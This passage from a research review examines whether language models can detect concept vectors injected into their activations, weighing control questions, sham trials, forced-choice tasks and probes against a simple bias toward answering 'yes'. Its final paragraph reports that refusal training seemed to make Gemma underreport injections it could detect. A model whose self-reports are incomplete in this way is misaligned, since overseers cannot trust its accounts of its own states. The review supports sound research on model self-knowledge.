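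Lederman and Mahowald then kept the framing of the injection prompt, including its statement that half the trials were controls, and changed only the claim the model was asked about. At one layer and strength, the steered Qwen reported having hands it could feel in 29% of its coherent answers. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, which it never did without steering. At similar settings, it reported real injections 30–60% of the time. If we take the top of that range and assume a 1% false-alarm rate for all three questions, d′ would be 2.6 for injected thoughts, 1.8 for hands and 1.3 for the cow. By this rough estimate, about two-thirds of the apparent sensitivity to injected thoughts also appears with the question about hands.

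Lederman and Mahowald also showed the steered model a transcript involving another model and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that model. At many layers, the steered model answered "yes" as often as when asked about itself. At early layers, it answered "yes" less often about the other model, which they first took as evidence that the steered model had direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this reading when long prompts about the steered model itself also lowered the rate of "yes" answers. With a short prompt about another model, the rate rose again, though often not to the level for the steered model itself.

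### A correlation of 0.999

In a much smaller model, the push toward "yes" accounts for the whole effect. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, recorded the margins of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 40 combinations of layer and strength. They asked either about an injected thought or about facts for which the answer is "no". Averaged over five strengths, injection changed the two margins almost equally:

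| Injection layer | Change on the injection question | Change on the control questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

At layer 0 and the highest strength, the margin rose by 3.19 on the injection question and 3.22 on the controls. The margin started at −3.96, so it still favored "no" on average. But adjusting for that starting preference gave a detection accuracy of 97.3%, which would have looked like excellent introspection without the controls.

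*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between the changes on the two kinds of question. The main text concludes that a shared push toward "yes" explains all of the apparent detection. An appendix gives the same correlation for a different control question and only 12 settings, but concludes that the model's "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection.

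The data support the main text. Real detection would move the margin on the injection question but not on the control, whereas a shared bias would move both together. The correlation near 1 doesn't quite prove a shared bias, because it would also occur if the injection question's margin always moved twice as far as the control's. The average difference between the two changes, −0.006 ± 0.033 logits, is stronger evidence. The appendix reports these same numbers as the control's own signal, but the control moved by more than 3 logits in the earlier experiment, so the appendix has probably mislabeled the difference.

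### Naming the concept

A general push toward "yes" wouldn't lead the model to name the right concept. But a vector for "bread" also makes the word "bread" more likely, and the model may claim a detection because that is the easiest way to work the word into its answer. Lindsey tested this with a prompt that invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

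Lederman and Mahowald found that detecting an injection and naming the injected concept are largely separate. Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those answers were "apple". When they stopped steering before the answer began, detection rates hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at middle and later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the answers than wrong ones. Much of the naming therefore seems to come from steering the model while it writes, which makes a correct name weak evidence that the model detected anything.

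Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the vector before asking the model to choose a concept by number from a shuffled list of nine. Making the word "bread" likelier doesn't directly favor any digit. With the best of 24 prompts, the chosen number gave 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept. The model correctly chose "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified cats or bread. These choices were read from a layer near the end of the model, where the signal was stronger than in the final output. Lederman and Mahowald object that the earlier steering could make a matching option likelier without the model recognizing that a concept had been injected.

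### Finding the altered sentence

A forced-choice test has no "yes" answer. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues gave the model ten numbered sentences, steered it on only one, and asked which one had the injected thought. They injected each sentence in turn, as with a balanced answer key, so chance was 10%.

The same Llama model that had shown no specific signal in its yes/no margins found the right sentence up to 88% of the time. It also picked the more strongly steered of two sentences up to 83% of the time, when chance was 50%. Both results held only for injections in early layers. The yes/no test had missed information that the model could use when the question was asked differently.

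Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained small models to find the altered sentence. Llama-1B's accuracy, averaged over layers and strengths, rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. They also report that the skill carried over to comparing injection strengths, where average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Chance on that test is 50%, so on average the model went from favoring the weaker injection to roughly guessing. At the best setting, it reached 100%.

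Finding the altered sentence may not require much introspection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a nine-sentence version of the task on OLMo 3 32B and trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe scored 37% even on the untrained model, compared with 11% when they shuffled the labels. An untrained network has no knowledge of itself, so the injection must leave a trace that passes through the layers and is easy to detect.

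After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe scored 98.3% while the model's own answers stayed at chance. In the finished base model, 89.6% of answers were correct with injection at layer 0, but only 37.7% at layer 6. A low score at one layer is therefore poor evidence that a model can't locate injections. Rubin and colleagues note that a preference for certain sentence numbers can affect the answers, even though a preference for "yes" can't.

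### Sham trials and a model trained to detect

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters. Each trial with altered activations was paired with a sham trial that used the same item and question but left the activations unchanged. Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of the altered trials and 90% of the shams, while Qwen2.5-7B never reported one in either. Across 11,216 pairs of trials from these two models, the AUC was 0.5007, and an equivalence test ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points.

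This doesn't contradict the results on Opus 4.1, because Ferrara used operations such as scaling or replacing activations rather than injecting concepts. The models Ferrara tested were also far smaller than Qwen3-235B.

Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of intervention, to check that the method could register a detection. On directions outside its training data, the model reported all 100 interventions and none of the 100 shams, for a d′ of 5.15. That is the highest value possible with 100 trials of each kind, because the 1/(2N) correction changes the rates from 100% and 0% to 99.5% and 0.5%. With 1,000 perfect trials of each kind, d′ would be 6.58, so the result is better described as an error rate below about 3%.

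The trained model shows that the scoring works, but its d′ doesn't show what it learned. A model that had learned to give a positive answer to any question whenever its activations were disturbed would get the same score. Sham trials can't detect this because they leave the activations undisturbed. The evaluator would have to ask unrelated questions during the intervention to check for it, as Lindsey did.

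Some models did respond to disturbance in general. Phi-4 reported a change in 58% of trials with a random perturbation, but in only 30% with the intended intervention. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) likewise found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of the input text. They conclude that success on such tests may reflect a general ability to detect anomalies.

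Qwen2.5-7B's answers never varied, but its stated confidence that nothing had changed averaged 0.86 in sham trials and 0.62 in altered ones. This confidence distinguished the two kinds of trial with an AUC of 0.647. It is unclear whether the drop is specific to questions about the model's own state, since a disturbance might lower its confidence in any answer.

### Evidence against a simple push toward "yes"

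*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed case for real detection, mainly using Gemma3-27B. If a vector only added a fixed amount, α(w·v), to the margin for "yes", reversing the vector would reverse the sign of that amount, so a vector and its opposite could never both make "yes" more likely. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and steered in both directions along the difference between their vectors. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection. Lindsey also found that reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals in Opus 4.1. These results rule out a single linear shift in the margin as the full explanation, but a model that says "yes" more often after any disturbance could still produce them.

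The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. With answers so evenly split, even a small push toward "yes" should have raised that rate, but injection didn't raise it. The post-trained version detected some injections and had no false alarms. In a similar comparison on OLMo, discrimination first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The vectors don't favor "yes" in every version of a model, so post-training must have changed how the model responds to them.

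Macar and colleagues traced the model's reports of injected concepts to features that respond to many different injections and suppress other features that support a default "no". This could be a detection mechanism. But if the suppressed features support "no" on other questions too, suppressing them would also bias the model toward "yes".

Lederman and Mahowald's measurements suggest the effect is more specific than that. They read the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the middle layers on trials where the model ended up denying an injection. Injection often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000. On their plain control questions, it usually lowered the ratio or left it unchanged.

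Post-training may also make models reluctant to report what they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The new rates give a d′ of 1.8 and a c of 0.55. The original d′ is uncertain because it depends on a false-alarm rate too low to measure. If the true rate was 0.1%, d′ was already about 1.85 and c was 2.2. In that case, a lower criterion could explain all of the gain in hits, which fits Macar and colleagues' view that refusal training had suppressed an existing ability.
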